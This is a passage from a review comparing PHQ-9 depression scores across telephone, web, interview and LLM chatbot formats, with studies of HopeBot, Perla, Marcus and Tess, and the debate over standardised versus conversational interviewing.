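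The telephone answers were also less consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of 0.83 against 0.88 face to face. Part of the drop occurred because the telephone patients' totals were less spread out, with a standard deviation of 6.16 instead of 6.86. With the same amount of random error in both groups, the narrower spread alone would have lowered alpha to about 0.85. The rest of the drop corresponds to a typical error of about 2.5 points by telephone and 2.4 face to face, a difference that a clinician would hardly notice.

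That calculation helps interpret the reliability figures from other studies. The meta-analysis *Charting the course of depression care* found an average alpha of 0.87 across 47 studies of self-administered forms and 0.81 across only 11 studies of interviews. It classed two more studies as face to face, and these averaged 0.80, with a confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.88 that includes the average for forms. Chance explained very little of the variation between studies, and their samples, languages and settings differed along with the format. Interviews may well add some noise, but probably not enough to account for the whole gap of 0.06.

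*Internal structure and factorial invariance of the Patient Health Questionnaire −9 (PHQ-9)* (Flores-Kanter, Moretti and colleagues, 2026) compared 4,803 people in Argentina who answered online with 1,046 who answered by telephone. The comparison excluded another 98 people who answered in person at a psychological service. The PHQ-9 narrowly passed the test for equal loadings and thresholds across the two formats. The comparative fit index fell by 0.009 from the least restricted model, and the usual limit is 0.01. In the same data, the index did not fall at all when the team compared men with women or younger with older people. The RMSEA was 0.094, above the usual limit of 0.08.

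The two groups also differed in more than format. The online participants had found the questionnaire through Facebook, while the telephone participants were employed people in seven cities, recruited by random sampling. Either difference could have worsened the model's fit. Flores-Kanter and colleagues acknowledged that the groups' unequal sizes may also have made real problems harder to detect. Their result is reasonable evidence that no single item works very differently by telephone, but, like Harel's, it can't rule out a shift across all the items.

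### Surveys that found better mental health in interviews

Scores can differ between survey formats even when a questionnaire meets the standard for strict invariance, the level that is supposed to make raw totals comparable. Zager Kocjan, Lavtar and Sočan (2022), in *The effects of survey mode on self-reported psychological functioning*, analysed answers from 9,900 people who took part in a Slovenian national health survey, some on the web and some face to face. The survey included the PHQ-8 and two questionnaires on life satisfaction and well-being. After adjusting for the kinds of people who tended to use each format, the researchers found strict invariance on all three questionnaires, but the people who answered face to face still reported notably better mental health.

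Zager Kocjan and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to socially desirable responding, which can shift all the items together. They also describe a German study by Zhang and colleagues that found the same pattern with 13 mental health scales. The thresholds were at least partly equal across web, paper, telephone and face-to-face formats, but the averages differed between interviews and forms on most of the scales.

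The Slovenian adjustment can't rule out that people who feel worse avoid face-to-face interviews. Asking the same people in several formats reduces this problem. Cernat, Couper and Ofstedal (2016), in *Estimation of Mode Effects in the Health and Retirement Study Using Measurement Models*, used data from 3,251 members of a long-running American panel who answered questions about depression face to face, by telephone and on the web. The organisers randomly assigned people to a face-to-face or telephone interview in 2010 and gave them the other in 2012, with the web survey in between. The depression scale, which was not the PHQ-9, again showed systematic differences between the interviews and the web. The main weaknesses are that a year or more passed between formats and that the web survey always came second.

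In *Comparison of Self-Reported Telephone Interviewing and Web-Based Survey Responses*, Milton, Ellis and colleagues (2017) also surveyed the same people twice. About half of the 101 participants, Australians aged 16 to 25, began with the telephone and half with the web. Answers differed significantly on 14 of 42 items, and for 13 of those items, people agreed less often by telephone. Thoughts of suicide in the past year were reported by 11.1% by telephone and 18.4% on the web, and concern about body image by 34.7% and 65.3%. Participants also rated how likely various questions were to make people answer falsely. Answers differed between formats for five of the eight questions they rated most sensitive and none of the four they rated least sensitive. One of the sensitive questions on which answers did not differ asked people to rate their overall mental health.

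The suicide result doesn't contradict the very small DIF that Harel's team found on item 9. If people hold back on low mood, worthlessness and self-harm to a similar degree, item 9 will show no DIF even though fewer people admit to thoughts of self-harm. The questions and populations also differed.

### Testing the explanations

The setting is one possible explanation. Patients who want help have a reason to report their symptoms, while people in a population survey gain nothing by admitting to them. Kroenke's telephone check fits this, since the primary care patients' averages were almost identical in the two formats. But they always filled in the form first, so some may have repeated answers they remembered. The German headache patients are a counterexample, because their mental health scores were clearly better by telephone. Harel's sample is also mixed, as 31% came from non-medical settings.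 Setting probably matters, but none of these studies isolates its effect.

Differences between samples explain more, and they can create or hide a gap between formats. In an earlier national survey with separate groups, the Australian team had found that 59% of young people reported high or very high distress on the web and only 21% by telephone. When Milton's team later asked the same people mental health questions in both formats, no question showed a gap nearly that large, though the two studies' questions were not identical.

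*Mode differences in a mixed-mode health interview survey among adults* (Hoebel, von der Lippe and colleagues, 2014) compared 746 people in Germany who answered on paper, 414 on the web and 411 by telephone. Contrary to the usual pattern, current depression, measured by counting PHQ-8 symptoms rather than points, was more common in the telephone group (15.3%) than in the web group (10.1%). After the researchers adjusted for age, income, education and other characteristics, the difference was no longer statistically significant, but it had shrunk only from 5.2 percentage points to 4.3. With about 400 people in each of these two groups, the study was too small to distinguish a real difference of that size from chance, so it is weak evidence that differences between the people in the two groups explained the gap.

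Most of these researchers favour privacy as the explanation, and the Australian results are the best evidence for it. But privacy can't explain everything in the German survey. Telephone respondents had the highest rate of depression on the PHQ-8, yet they gave the most positive answers to other questions about mental health. After adjustment, 39.2% of them said they never felt depressed, compared with 28.4% on the web, and 4.9% had poor well-being, compared with 11.8% on paper.

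The order of the answer options could explain part of this contradiction. People who hear a list tend to choose from its end, and people who read one tend to choose from its beginning. *Mode Effects Between Telephone and Web Interviews in the Post-COVID-19 Questionnaire Survey* (Herrera-Espejel, Pohlabeln and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cernat and colleagues found this pattern on a depression scale. The PHQ-8's options end with "nearly every day", so hearing them would raise scores. The options for how often people felt depressed ended with "never", so hearing them would lead people to report less depression. This is only a conjecture, and it doesn't fit the well-being questions, whose standard version starts with the most favourable answer. Still, it shows how the order of the options could counteract any reluctance to admit symptoms.

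Interviews can bring out more symptoms as well as fewer, as they did in Herrera-Espejel's own study, CoVerlauf, which was about COVID-19 rather than depression. Of 1,779 infected people in Bremen, 395 chose a telephone interview with a study nurse and 1,384 chose a web questionnaire. From a list of 13 symptoms, the telephone group recalled an average of 5.09 from the time of infection and the web group 4.75. When the researchers weighted the telephone group to resemble the web group in age, education and other characteristics, the gap grew from 0.34 to 0.97 symptoms, so differences between the people who chose each format had hidden most of the format's effect. The two groups reported almost the same average number of current symptoms.

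Most people have little reason to hide a cough, and a nurse on the telephone may help them remember one from months ago. The PHQ-9 asks about more embarrassing problems over a much shorter period. An interviewer might make someone less willing to report feeling like a failure but more likely to remember a week of bad sleep, and the total score would show only the net effect.

No single difference in setting, sample or instrument explains the disagreement, but much of it disappears once the results are stated precisely. The PHQ-9's items relate to one another in roughly the same way in all the usual formats. Average scores can still differ, most plausibly by indicating better mental health when a person asks the questions, though the German PHQ-8 figures show that this doesn't always happen.

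### From these formats to chatbots

A chatbot that shows the original items and lets people tap one of the four options is most like a web form. The evidence suggests that its items will work much as they do on other screens, though the tiredness item is the most likely exception. Average scores should also be close to a web form's if people treat the chatbot as software. If they react to it as they would to an interviewer, the population surveys suggest that scores will be somewhat lower. This evidence doesn't show how much one person's score would differ between a form and a chatbot.

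This evidence is much less relevant to chatbots that hold a real conversation. In all the PHQ-9 formats compared here, the wording of the items stayed fixed and the respondent chose the option. Telephone interviewers asked the questions aloud, but they did not reword the items or decide whether "maybe sometimes" was worth 1 point or 2. We therefore can't use equal thresholds on paper and by telephone to infer the thresholds a language model applies when it matches a reply to a response option.

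The open questions in CoVerlauf give a rough idea of what free conversation changes. Participants could add symptoms that were not on the list, both for the time of infection and for the time of the interview. Telephone respondents used 45% of these opportunities and web respondents 14%, and the difference remained large after adjustment for age, illness and education. But the researchers could identify an additional symptom in only 60% of the telephone replies, compared with 71% of the web replies. Telephone respondents therefore gave more usable replies per opportunity, but also more unusable ones. Such remarks do not affect the score on a paper PHQ-9, whereas a chatbot that scores free replies has to classify which of them count.

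## PHQ-9 scores from chatbots compared with scores from forms

Very few studies have given the same people the PHQ-9 both by chatbot and on a form. In the main ones, people answered the chatbot in their own words, and software sorted their replies into the form's four answer options. The most detailed study tested HopeBot, the GPT-4o chatbot that asks again when a reply is vague. Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and user evaluation of HopeBot*, found that its scores agreed closely with the form's on average, but more than a quarter of participants fell into a different severity band on each.

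### What HopeBot's participants did

Guo and colleagues recruited adults in Britain and China through social media and posters. Each participant filled in an ordinary online PHQ-9 in English or Mandarin, then talked to HopeBot in the same session by typing or speaking. HopeBot's replies appeared on screen, and a synthetic voice read them aloud.

HopeBot began with up to 20 turns of general conversation to put the person at ease, then asked the nine items in order. GPT-4o matched each reply to an answer option, and ordinary program code converted the options into points and added them up. GPT-4o could therefore cause a scoring error only by matching a reply to the wrong option. HopeBot then showed the person their item scores, total and severity band, with some advice.

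At every turn, the software also searched a library of therapy transcripts, emotional-support dialogues and helpline listings, and added up to six passages to GPT-4o's prompt. It chose the passages based on the person's latest message, so no two people had quite the same interview. A full session took about 25 minutes, while the form takes two or three. The study therefore compared a short form with a long conversation that included the PHQ-9. If the opening talk reminded someone of a bad week, any effect on their score would count as an effect of the chatbot.

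The team analysed data from 132 of the 191 people who enrolled. The two totals were identical for 59 of them (44.7%). The median absolute difference was 1 point and the mean was 1.26, while the average signed difference was 0.05. The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.92. Yet the two totals fell in neighbouring severity bands for 37 people (28.0%). The preprint, *Development and Evaluation of HopeBot*, gave slightly different figures for the same 132 people, with an ICC of 0.91 and a mean absolute difference of 1.33.

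### Why small differences moved so many people between bands

The average signed difference is close to zero because increases and decreases cancelled out. Moves into and out of each band also largely offset each other. With HopeBot, 37 people changed bands, but the net change was only five people: the minimal band shrank from 51 people to 48, the mild band grew from 42 to 47, and the moderate and severe bands each lost one person.

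The 28% is close to what we should expect, because most of the bands are five points wide. If totals are spread evenly within the bands, a one-point difference moves one person in five across a boundary, and a two-point difference moves two in five. An average difference of 1.26 points should therefore move about 25% of people into a different band.

The ICC is high partly because participants ranged from having no symptoms to being severely depressed. Among people who scored 10 or more on the form, whose totals covered a narrower range, the ICC was only 0.785, even though the gap between their chatbot and form scores was not significantly larger than other people's.

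The limits of agreement are more useful to a clinician. About 95% of the differences fell between −4.24 and 4.15 points, so a person who scores 8 on the form could plausibly score anything from 4 to 12 with HopeBot. That range covers parts of three severity bands and includes the cut-off of 10. Guo and colleagues didn't report how many of the 37 people crossed the cut-off rather than another boundary.

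The average difference is much more certain. With 132 people and this much variation in their differences, the true average difference for similar people who take the two versions in this order is probably within half a point of zero. HopeBot could therefore replace the form much more safely for estimating a group's average than for deciding whether one person scores at least 10.

### Memory and the order of the formats

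Every participant filled in the form before talking to HopeBot, so memory of their earlier answers could have made the formats look more alike than they are. Guo and colleagues acknowledged this and recommended that future studies vary the order or leave time between the two versions.

No group filled in the form twice, so we can't tell how much of the four-point spread HopeBot caused. The closest benchmark is a German clinic study by Erbe and colleagues, cited by Dosovitsky and colleagues, in which paper and computer versions of the PHQ-9 correlated at 0.92. The rank correlation between HopeBot and the form was also 0.92. This is encouraging, although the two studies may have differed in their participants and in the time between versions.

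Participants usually talked to Perla, the Spanish chatbot that matches replies against lists of phrases, before filling in the form. For *Perla*, Arrabales (2020) recruited 276 adults on social media and asked them to talk to the chatbot and fill in an online PHQ-9. Those who didn't fill in the form received email reminders. 108 people completed both versions, up to 14 days apart. Their totals correlated at 0.91 and differed by 1.88 points on average. The average difference was larger than HopeBot's 1.26, but some people had two weeks to forget their answers or feel better. Arrabales found no significant relationship between the number of days and the size of the difference.

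Of the 108 people, 31 (28.7%) scored 10 or more with Perla, compared with 24 (22.2%) on the form. Arrabales reported that the difference was not statistically significant, but used a one-way analysis of variance, which treats the two sets of scores as if they came from different people. The reported sensitivity and specificity imply that 23 people scored 10 or more on both, eight only with Perla, and one only on the form. If disagreements in the two directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time.

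This is modest evidence of a real difference, which has at least two possible causes. Perla may raise scores, or people may report fewer symptoms the second time they are asked. Repetition also makes the HopeBot result uncertain, because a drop in scores from being asked twice could hide an increase caused by the chatbot.

Perla's wording could also have raised its scores. Perla asks how often the person has felt tired or had trouble sleeping, without the form's phrase "bothered by", so people may count symptoms that don't bother them. Only Perla's first question mentions the last two weeks, so some people may have thought about a longer period when answering the other eight.

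Marcus, the chatbot with a trained text classifier, is the only one of the three tested in a study that randomized whether people saw the chatbot or the form first. Toulme, Nanaw and Apostolellis ran the study, *Marcus* (2023), mainly with American college students. Survey software set the order, and 81 people completed both versions. The average total was 10.05 with Marcus and 10.44 on the form, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The totals correlated at 0.863. The published averages, standard deviations and correlation imply limits of agreement from about −7.6 to 6.8 points, much wider than HopeBot's.

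The random order did not fully cancel the effects of repetition, because 49 of the 81 people started with Marcus and only 32 with the form. If scores fell by a full point the second time, though, this imbalance would change the average difference by only about 0.2 points. Toulme and colleagues did not report scores separately for each order, so we can't tell from their results whether talking to Marcus first changed how people later filled in the form, as telephone interviews seem to have done in the German headache study.

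Memory alone probably doesn't explain HopeBot's closer agreement, because Marcus's participants also answered both versions within a short time, yet their scores agreed much less well. The software is one likely reason for the difference. Marcus's classifier learned mainly from Perla's phrases, translated from Spanish, and some participants complained that it did not understand them, whereas HopeBot could ask what a person meant. But the participants also differed, and no study has compared HopeBot with a version that can't ask follow-up questions.

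### Matching totals with different item scores

Perla's study also compared the nine items separately. Perla and the form recorded the same option for 57% of people on the concentration item and 91% on the self-harm item, with the other items in between. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) ranged from 0.31 for slowed or restless movement to 0.72 for self-harm.

The average absolute differences on the nine items add up to 3.73 points per person, about twice the average difference of 1.88 between totals, so about half of the item differences cancelled out in the totals. For example, a person might score a point higher on sleep with Perla and a point lower on appetite. Their total would stay the same, but the number of symptoms that count towards major depression could change.

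Cronbach's alpha was 0.81 for Perla and 0.88 for the form. Perla's figure equals the average for interviews in *Charting the course of depression care*, but here both figures come from the same people, so differences between samples can't explain the gap. Perla's sorting of free replies probably added some noise.

HopeBot also scored every item, but Guo and colleagues published comparisons of only the totals. The totals agreed closely, but differences on individual items could have cancelled out here too. Guo and colleagues also reported no test of measurement invariance, and 132 people would be a small sample for one. Only 14 participants scored 15 or more on the form, so the study provides little information about how people with many frequent symptoms choose between the two highest options. Marcus gave researchers only a total, so its items can't be compared.

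### What a chatbot's internal consistency can show

The Tess study, the largest study of a PHQ-9 chatbot, did not include a form for comparison, although the chatbot version's alpha of 0.896 was as good as the paper form's. Dosovitsky and colleagues also checked whether a single factor, depression, could explain how the answers varied together. They randomly split the 3,895 people with valid answers in half, explored the structure in one half and tested it in the other.

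| Measure of fit for one factor | First half | Second half | Usual standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index (CFI) | 0.925 | 0.932 | Above 0.95 |
| Root mean square error of approximation (RMSEA) | 0.080 | 0.086 | Below 0.08 |

The paper's abstract describes this fit as good, but its results section rates it poor on some measures and mediocre or good on others. When the researchers allowed two factors, the sleep and tiredness items formed a separate factor. Ryan's team had found that the same two items were unusually closely related among London patients. Tess's questions therefore seem to relate to one another in much the same way as the PHQ-9 items do elsewhere.

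But this doesn't show that Tess's scores match scores from a form. Alpha and factor analysis depend on how answers vary from person to person. Suppose Tess raised everyone's score on each item by 0.3 points, ignoring that scores are whole numbers with a maximum of 3. The average total would rise by 2.7 points, but the correlations between items, alpha and the fit of the factor model would not change.

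High consistency can also come from careless answering. Tess repeated the meaning of the numbers only in every other question. Someone who kept typing 3 without thinking about each symptom would make the items agree better but the score less accurate. There is no evidence that many people did this, but a high alpha doesn't rule it out.

Before the PHQ-9, people answered Tess's questions about their social support, friendships, loneliness and confidence, which may also have affected their scores. Thinking about loneliness for ten minutes could make someone's last two weeks seem worse. To isolate the effect of the chatbot, researchers would need to give a randomly chosen group the same sequence of questions on a form.

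### Missing participants and hand-copied totals

The people who remained in these studies may have been easier for a chatbot to score than those who didn't. Guo and colleagues excluded 59 of the 191 people enrolled (31%). Of these, 32 had completed less than 80% of the questionnaire, 12 had submitted incoherent or AI-generated answers, and 15 had given empty answers to open questions, such as a single word. People who write one word in a survey may do the same in a chat, which gives a language model the least information to score. Depression can also make it harder to finish a long survey. HopeBot's figures therefore describe people who were willing to write a good deal, and 89% of them had a university degree.

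With Marcus, the order affected how many people finished. Of the 71 people assigned to use Marcus first, 69% completed both versions, compared with 54% of the 59 who saw the form first. People had to follow a link or install an app to reach Marcus, and many who had already filled in the form didn't do so. Even more people dropped out with Perla, where 168 of the 276 who talked to the chatbot never filled in the form.

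Copying mistakes could account for some of the large disagreements between the two scores in the Marcus study. The survey software recorded the form's score, but participants had to copy the chatbot's score into the survey by hand. Ethics rules prevented the researchers from giving participants identifying numbers, so the researchers couldn't check the copied scores against Marcus's own records.

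In HopeBot's final survey, reproduced in the preprint, participants were asked to enter both of their totals, one after the other, and then to say whether the two differed and which they trusted more. The published paper doesn't make clear whether the analysis used these entries or the software's records. If it used the entries, typing errors could have reduced the agreement between the formats, and a wish to appear consistent could have increased it. Participants must also have known their form total by the time of the survey. Anyone who knew it before the conversation could have tried to match that total as well as their nine earlier answers.

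The table gives the approximate limits of agreement for each chatbot. The figure for Perla was calculated from the published average difference and its standard deviation, assuming that the two versions had the same average.

| Study and chatbot | Format | Design | People analysed | Agreement of totals | Still untested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues, HopeBot | Clarifying model | Form first, same session | 132 | ICC 0.92, limits about ±4 points | Other order, repeated form, single items |
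| Arrabales, Perla | Sorted replies | Usually chatbot first, 0 to 14 days apart | 108 | Correlation 0.91, limits about ±5 points | Other order, repeated form |
| Toulme and colleagues, Marcus | Sorted replies | Random order | 81 | Correlation 0.86, limits about ±7 points | Effect of order, repeated form, single items |
| Dosovitsky and colleagues, Tess | Fixed answers | Chatbot only | 3,895 | Not measured | Any difference from a form |

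Tess's format should be the easiest to match to a form, but the Tess study didn't test this. The published HopeBot paper seems to be the only direct comparison of PHQ-9 scores from a chatbot and a form to appear in 2026. No large randomised comparison with a language-model chatbot seems to exist yet.

### When the two scores disagree

These studies treat the form as the standard, but a person may tick a box hastily and give a better answer when a chatbot asks. Among the 75 HopeBot participants who explained which result they trusted, 53 chose HopeBot's, 14 chose the form's and 8 trusted both equally. Many of those who preferred HopeBot said its guidance had helped them. Others said its prompts had made them overthink. Participants had also received HopeBot's result most recently, at the end of a long and mostly friendly conversation. No clinician interviewed them, so their preferences can't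 show which score was more accurate.

In *ConvScale*, Qin, Meng and colleagues (2026) examined such disagreements item by item on another questionnaire, a ten-item scale of self-efficacy, or confidence in one's ability to cope. Half of the 18 participants began with the form and half with an AI interview. In the interview, the AI covered each item in conversation and a language model then assigned the scores, so participants did not choose the numbers themselves.

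Neither the item scores nor the total scores differed significantly between the two formats, but with only 18 people, only large differences would have been significant. The totals correlated at just 0.58, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.16 to 0.82. Internal consistency (Cronbach's alpha) fell from 0.849 on the form to 0.598 in the interview.

Qin and colleagues then showed participants both scores for the items on which they differed, together with the model's reasons. In 72 such cases, participants chose the model's score 38 times, their own form score 31 times and a different score 3 times. Some said the interview had reminded them of abilities they had played down on the form. Others objected that the model had generalized from a single example. Because participants saw reasons only for the model's score, the nearly even split is weak evidence in the interview's favor.

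A better way to judge between scores is to compare them with an independent diagnosis. *Evaluating the Efficacy of AI-Based Interactive Assessments Using Large Language Models* compared a PHQ-9 form with a GPT-based conversation built on a short version of the Beck Depression Inventory, another depression questionnaire. Among 115 participants, the two totals correlated at only 0.45. The conversation's classification agreed well with whether people had a current diagnosis of depression (kappa = 0.72). But the two questionnaires ask about different symptoms and use different answer options, so the study can't separate the effect of the conversation from that of the questions. That would require giving the same questionnaire in both formats and comparing each result with the diagnosis.

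## When the chatbot explains or rewords a question

People read the PHQ-9 in different ways even before a chatbot explains it, because the word "bothered" leaves it unclear whether to count symptoms they don't mind. In *Interpretation Issues With the Patient Health Questionnaire Instructions*, Panayiotou, Razum and colleagues (2025) tested which reading people use.

### Frequency or bother

The study covered 503 American adults from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and 349 people with depression who were taking part in a clinical study. After completing the PHQ-8, they answered three more questions. For the first, they imagined a week in which they overslept nearly every day and were comfortable with it, and said how they would answer the item on sleeping too much. The intended answer was "not at all", because the oversleeping didn't bother them. For the second, they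 said what they had based their own PHQ-8 answers on. For the third, they said how they would answer in future, now that they had thought about the difference.

| | General sample (503) | Clinical sample (342 answered) |
|---|---|---|
| **Oversleeping without minding it** | | |
| "Not at all" (intended answer) | 54.7% | 15.5% |
| "Nearly every day" | 40.0% | 75.1% |
| Another option | 5.4% | 9.4% |
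| **Own answers were based on** | | |
| How often the problems bothered them | 21.3% | 11.7% |
| How often the problems occurred | 47.5% | 47.1% |
| Both | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| **Future answers would be based on** | | |
| How often the problems bothered them | 22.3% | 9.9% |
| How often the problems occurred | 37.8% | 35.4% |
| Both | 40.0% | 54.7% |

Panayiotou and colleagues counted the answer "both" as a misreading, which seems harsh, since "how often have you been bothered" mentions both frequency and bother. The oversleeping question is better evidence of misreading because it has one intended answer, and three-quarters of the clinical sample chose the option furthest from it. People also don't seem to follow a consistent rule. More than half of the general sample gave the intended answer about oversleeping, but only about a fifth said they had answered their own items that way.

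A retired baker might wake at three every night, be unable to get back to sleep, and happily listen to the radio until morning. The baker would score 0 on the sleep item by reading it as intended, 3 by reading it as a question about frequency, and might settle on 1 or 2 by weighing both. If the other eight answers add up to 8, the total is 8 on the first reading and 11 on the second, so the reading alone determines whether the baker screens positive.

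The form doesn't show which reading the baker used. In conversation, the baker will probably say something like "every night, but I quite enjoy it". The score will then be 0 if the chatbot asks how often the waking has been a bother, and 3 if it just matches "every night" to an option. Perla's wording, which leaves out "bothered by", makes a 3 more likely.

HealthDay (2026) quotes Zachary Cohen, the study's senior author, as saying that "the 'bothered by' part really matters" because the purpose is usually to find symptoms of depression. But someone so withdrawn that skipped meals no longer bother them would score lower under the intended reading, even though their indifference may itself be a sign of depression.

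The reading people chose was unrelated to their PHQ-8 totals in both samples. But the clinical sample also completed a second depression questionnaire, the QIDS, and there people who answered by frequency scored about a third of a standard deviation lower than people who considered both. If the frequency group was less depressed but reached similar PHQ-8 totals, reading the form that way may have added points. This is only suggestive, because the groups were different people and the study used slightly adapted versions of the PHQ-8.

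### The same words or the same meaning

Survey researchers have argued for decades about whether an interviewer should resolve this kind of confusion. In standardised interviewing, the interviewer reads every question exactly as written. If a respondent asks what a question means, the interviewer repeats it or says "whatever it means to you". In conversational interviewing, the interviewer also reads the written question first, but can then explain it in any words that help.

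Conrad and Schober (2000), in *Clarifying Question Meaning in a Household Telephone Survey*, trace the case for standardisation largely to the methodologists Fowler and Mangione. If interviewers explain questions in their own words, respondents no longer answer the same question, and the results depend partly on which interviewer called. An interviewer may also explain a term wrongly or hint at an answer. But a misreading that is equally common in every group often does little harm to comparisons between groups or over time. Researchers who want to give respondents a definition can write it into the question, so that everyone hears it.

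Suchman and Jordan (1990), in *Interactional troubles in face-to-face survey interviews*, argued that the standardised interview relies on ordinary conversation while suppressing crucial parts of it. In conversation, people who aren't sure what a question means can ask, and the two sides talk until they think they understand each other. An interviewer who isn't allowed to do this reads the same words to people who understand them differently. On this view, standardised wording can make answers less comparable.

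Schober and Conrad (1997), in *Does Conversational Interviewing Reduce Survey Measurement Error?*, tested the two methods in a laboratory. Professional interviewers telephoned participants, who answered government survey questions on behalf of fictional characters, so the researchers knew the correct answers. One question was whether Pat, one of the characters, had more than one job. The answer was obvious if Pat babysat for one family, but if she babysat for several, it depended on the official definition, which counts the same kind of work for several employers as one job.

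Standardised and conversational interviews both produced almost perfect accuracy in the simple cases. In the complicated ones, accuracy was 27% in standardised interviews and 87% in conversational ones, according to a reanalysis of the same interviews in *Misunderstanding Standardized Language in Research Interviews* (Schober, Conrad and Fricker, 2004). The conversational interviews took longer, with the median time for 12 questions rising from 3.4 minutes to 11.5.

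The 2004 paper added interviews in which the interviewer either explained a term only when asked or read out the official definition word for word. These interviews were between the two extremes in both accuracy and length. People who could get help asked for it on only 47% of the complicated questions, and many who didn't ask answered wrongly without realising they had misunderstood.

Half of the laboratory cases were deliberately complicated, so Conrad and Schober repeated the comparison with 227 Americans who answered about their own homes and purchases. Everyone had a standardised interview first. About a week later, a random half had another standardised interview and the rest had a conversational one. People changed 11.0% of their answers in the second standardised interview and 21.8% in the conversational one. In the conversational interviews, 95% of the purchases people listed fitted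 the official definitions, compared with 57% in the standardised ones. The conversational interview took 9 minutes instead of 5.

In the transcribed interviews, respondents asked for an explanation on only 4% of questions, so almost all the help was unrequested. Most of it was also unnecessary, since 76% of the explanations left the answer unchanged. The interviewers offered definitions on 121 questions, and these were accurate on 116.

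These results counter part of the case for standardisation, and *Can Conversational Interviewing Improve Survey Response Quality without Increasing Interviewer Effects?* (West, Conrad and colleagues, 2018) counters another part. In its national face-to-face survey, conversational interviewing improved the answers without making them depend much more on the individual interviewer.

The worry about leading respondents is harder to dismiss. In one of the interviews that Schober and colleagues recorded, the interviewer asked whether anyone in the household had a business. The respondent mentioned Harry, who did some gardening on the side. The interviewer asked whether Harry advertised, then suggested that this was not really a business, and the respondent agreed but still wanted to call it work. Steering a respondent this way may be acceptable when an agency has defined "business" and the interviewer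 knows the definition. It would be much less acceptable on the PHQ-9 item that asks about feeling like a failure.

### What an explanation does to a PHQ-9 score

Conversational interviewing is expensive with human interviewers because they need training. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Conversational Interviewing*, therefore tested language models as "textbots" that probe and clarify inside ordinary web surveys. PHQ-9 chatbots that clarify items use the same idea for depression, but the evidence from government surveys only partly applies to them.

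The experiments on jobs and furniture counted an answer as accurate if it matched an official definition. The PHQ-9 form doesn't define "little energy" or "poor appetite", so a language model asked to explain them has to make up a definition. Conrad and Schober also warned against applying their results to opinions or sensitive facts. They listed "often" among the words that people may interpret differently, and were unsure whether anyone could clarify such questions without influencing the answers. Later work suggests that explanations also help people understand opinion questions, but the explanations could still influence their answers.

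Correcting a misreading always helps a statistical agency, which wants answers that fit its definition. It can make a PHQ-9 score harder to interpret, because the cut-off of 10 came from comparing diagnoses with the answers of patients who had filled in the form without help. If many of those patients answered by frequency, the cut-off already reflects their extra points. A chatbot that persuades the baker to answer 0 instead of 3 has applied the instructions correctly, but it then compares a corrected total with a cut-off based on uncorrected ones.

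The average effect may be modest. Suppose one user in five has a single symptom that occurs nearly every day but doesn't bother them, and three-quarters of these users would tick "nearly every day" on the form. If a chatbot explained "bothered by" to everyone and they all followed the explanation, the users who would have ticked that answer would each score 3 points lower, but the average total would fall by only 0.2 × 0.75 × 3, or 0.45 points.

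Other explanations could raise scores. Someone who says they haven't lost interest in things might reconsider if the chatbot mentions that putting off seeing friends can count. Whether the total rises or falls therefore depends on which items the chatbot explains and what it says about them.

Many chatbots explain an item only when the user asks or gives a vague reply. This will miss most cases of the "bothered by" problem, because people who answer by how often they had a symptom, not how often it bothered them, usually give a clear answer such as "nearly every day", which gives the software no reason to follow up. Pointing out the ambiguity may not be enough either. After thinking about the difference, only 9.9% of the clinical sample said they would answer by how often the problems bothered them, slightly fewer than said they had done so before. A chatbot would have to tell every user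 which reading to use.

Rewording an item can also change how severe a symptom has to be before people report it. More people will agree that they have been "a bit low" than that they have felt "down, depressed or hopeless", so the milder wording lowers the item's thresholds. Researchers could measure this shift and adjust the cut-off if a chatbot always used the same milder wording. But if the language model rewords the item differently in each conversation, some people get a version that is easier to agree with than others do, and no single adjustment will correct everyone's scores.

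Examples and sympathetic summaries carry a different risk, because they can suggest an answer. Suppose a person says, "I've been dragging myself to work," and the chatbot replies, "That sounds exhausting. So you've been tired nearly every day?" The person can agree in one word, but correcting the chatbot takes effort and may feel rude. If the true answer was "several days", agreeing adds two points to the score. The chatbot could have avoided this by asking, "On about how many days?" Nursing-home interviewers may repeat back what a resident seems to have said, but the chatbot here added a frequency the person never mentioned.

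*Development and Evaluation of HopeBot* reports that some users praised the chatbot's "examples that clarified my emotions". The examples may have helped them recognise a symptom they had overlooked or led them to report one they didn't have.

In a team of human interviewers, one may nudge people towards higher answers and another towards lower ones, so some of their biases cancel out. A chatbot that runs on one model with one prompt is more like a single interviewer who talks to everybody, so any tendency to suggest higher answers will affect the whole sample. When the developer switches to a new model, that tendency may change for all later respondents at once.

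### How closely AI interviewers follow a script

Whether these risks matter depends partly on how well AI interviewers stick to their questions. The most reassuring evidence comes from systems designed to read fixed questions. *AI Telephone Surveying* (Leybzon, Tirumala and colleagues, 2025) describes a telephone interviewer meant to read a survey of up to 123 questions word for word. The team tested it on members of an American survey panel, 30 of whom completed the second of two test surveys.

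In the first test, when people had to choose between "very liberal" and "somewhat liberal" and just said "liberal", the system recorded "somewhat liberal" without asking which they meant. The team changed it to ask. They also found that there is no ideal level of strictness, because an interviewer that accepts every answer collects worse data, but people may hang up on one that rejects too many.

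*Mic Drop or Data Flop?* (Tirumala, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reviewed this study and two others on AI voice interviewers. None of the three studies reported that the software had invented questions or answer options, or asked questions out of order. This is encouraging, but it doesn't establish how often such errors occur, and three of the four reviewers worked for the company that built one of the systems.

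In *Automated Survey Collection with LLM-based Conversational Agents*, Kaiyrbekov, Dobbins and Mooney (2025) had an AI agent ask 33 questions, most of them about health, in 40 telephone calls. GPT-4o then extracted 98% of the answers correctly from the transcripts. But the calls involved only eight participants, mostly from the researchers' own group, who played fictional people whose details they had studied beforehand, so they had little reason to hesitate or ask what a question meant. They still reported that the agent sometimes cut them off, spoke too fast, or mistook "male" for "mail".

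AI interviewers break their instructions more often when they write their own questions. In *When the Interviewer Is a Bot*, Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave a voice version of GPT-4o an outline for interviews about AI tools and told it to ask one question at a time. They classified all 428 of its turns in interviews with 15 students. Of the 230 turns that contained a question, 66 (28.7%) contained more than one, and participants often answered only the first. In a PHQ-9 interview, someone asked about tiredness and appetite in the same message might answer only one of the two items, and a scoring model might fill in a guessed score for the other.

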